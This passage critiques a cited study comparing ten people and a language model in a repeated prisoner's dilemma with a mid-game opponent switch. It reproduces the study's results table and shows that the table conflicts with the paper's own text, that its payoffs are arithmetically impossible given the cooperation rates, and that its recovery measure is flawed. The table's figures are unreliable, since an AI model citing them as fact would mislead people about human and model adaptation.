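The most direct comparison of people and a language model after a switch comes from Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. They changed the opponent's strategy in the middle of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Ten people and one language model played under the same conditions. The paper identifies the model only as the top performer among those tested.

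| Player and opponent | Rounds to recover | Cooperation rate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, fixed opponent | 3.2 | 78.5% | 4.12 |
| Model, fixed opponent | 2.1 | 81.4% | 4.25 |
| People, one switch | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 |
| Model, one switch | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 |

By these figures, the model recovered 1.7 rounds sooner than people. The paper's introduction contradicts this by describing models as slower than people to adapt. The paper also describes people as cooperating more after the switch, but the model has the higher rate in the table.

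The payoffs raise further doubts. A player can earn at most 3 in a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. A model that cooperates 81.4 per cent of the time can therefore average at most 3.37, but the table lists 4.25. All four rows have the same problem, so either the columns cover different rounds or some of the numbers are wrong.

"Recovery" is also an odd measure of adaptation. Singh and colleagues plot it as the return of cooperation to its level before the switch. In one of their conditions, the opponent switches from cooperating to always defecting, so a learner that recovered in this sense would be playing the wrong response.
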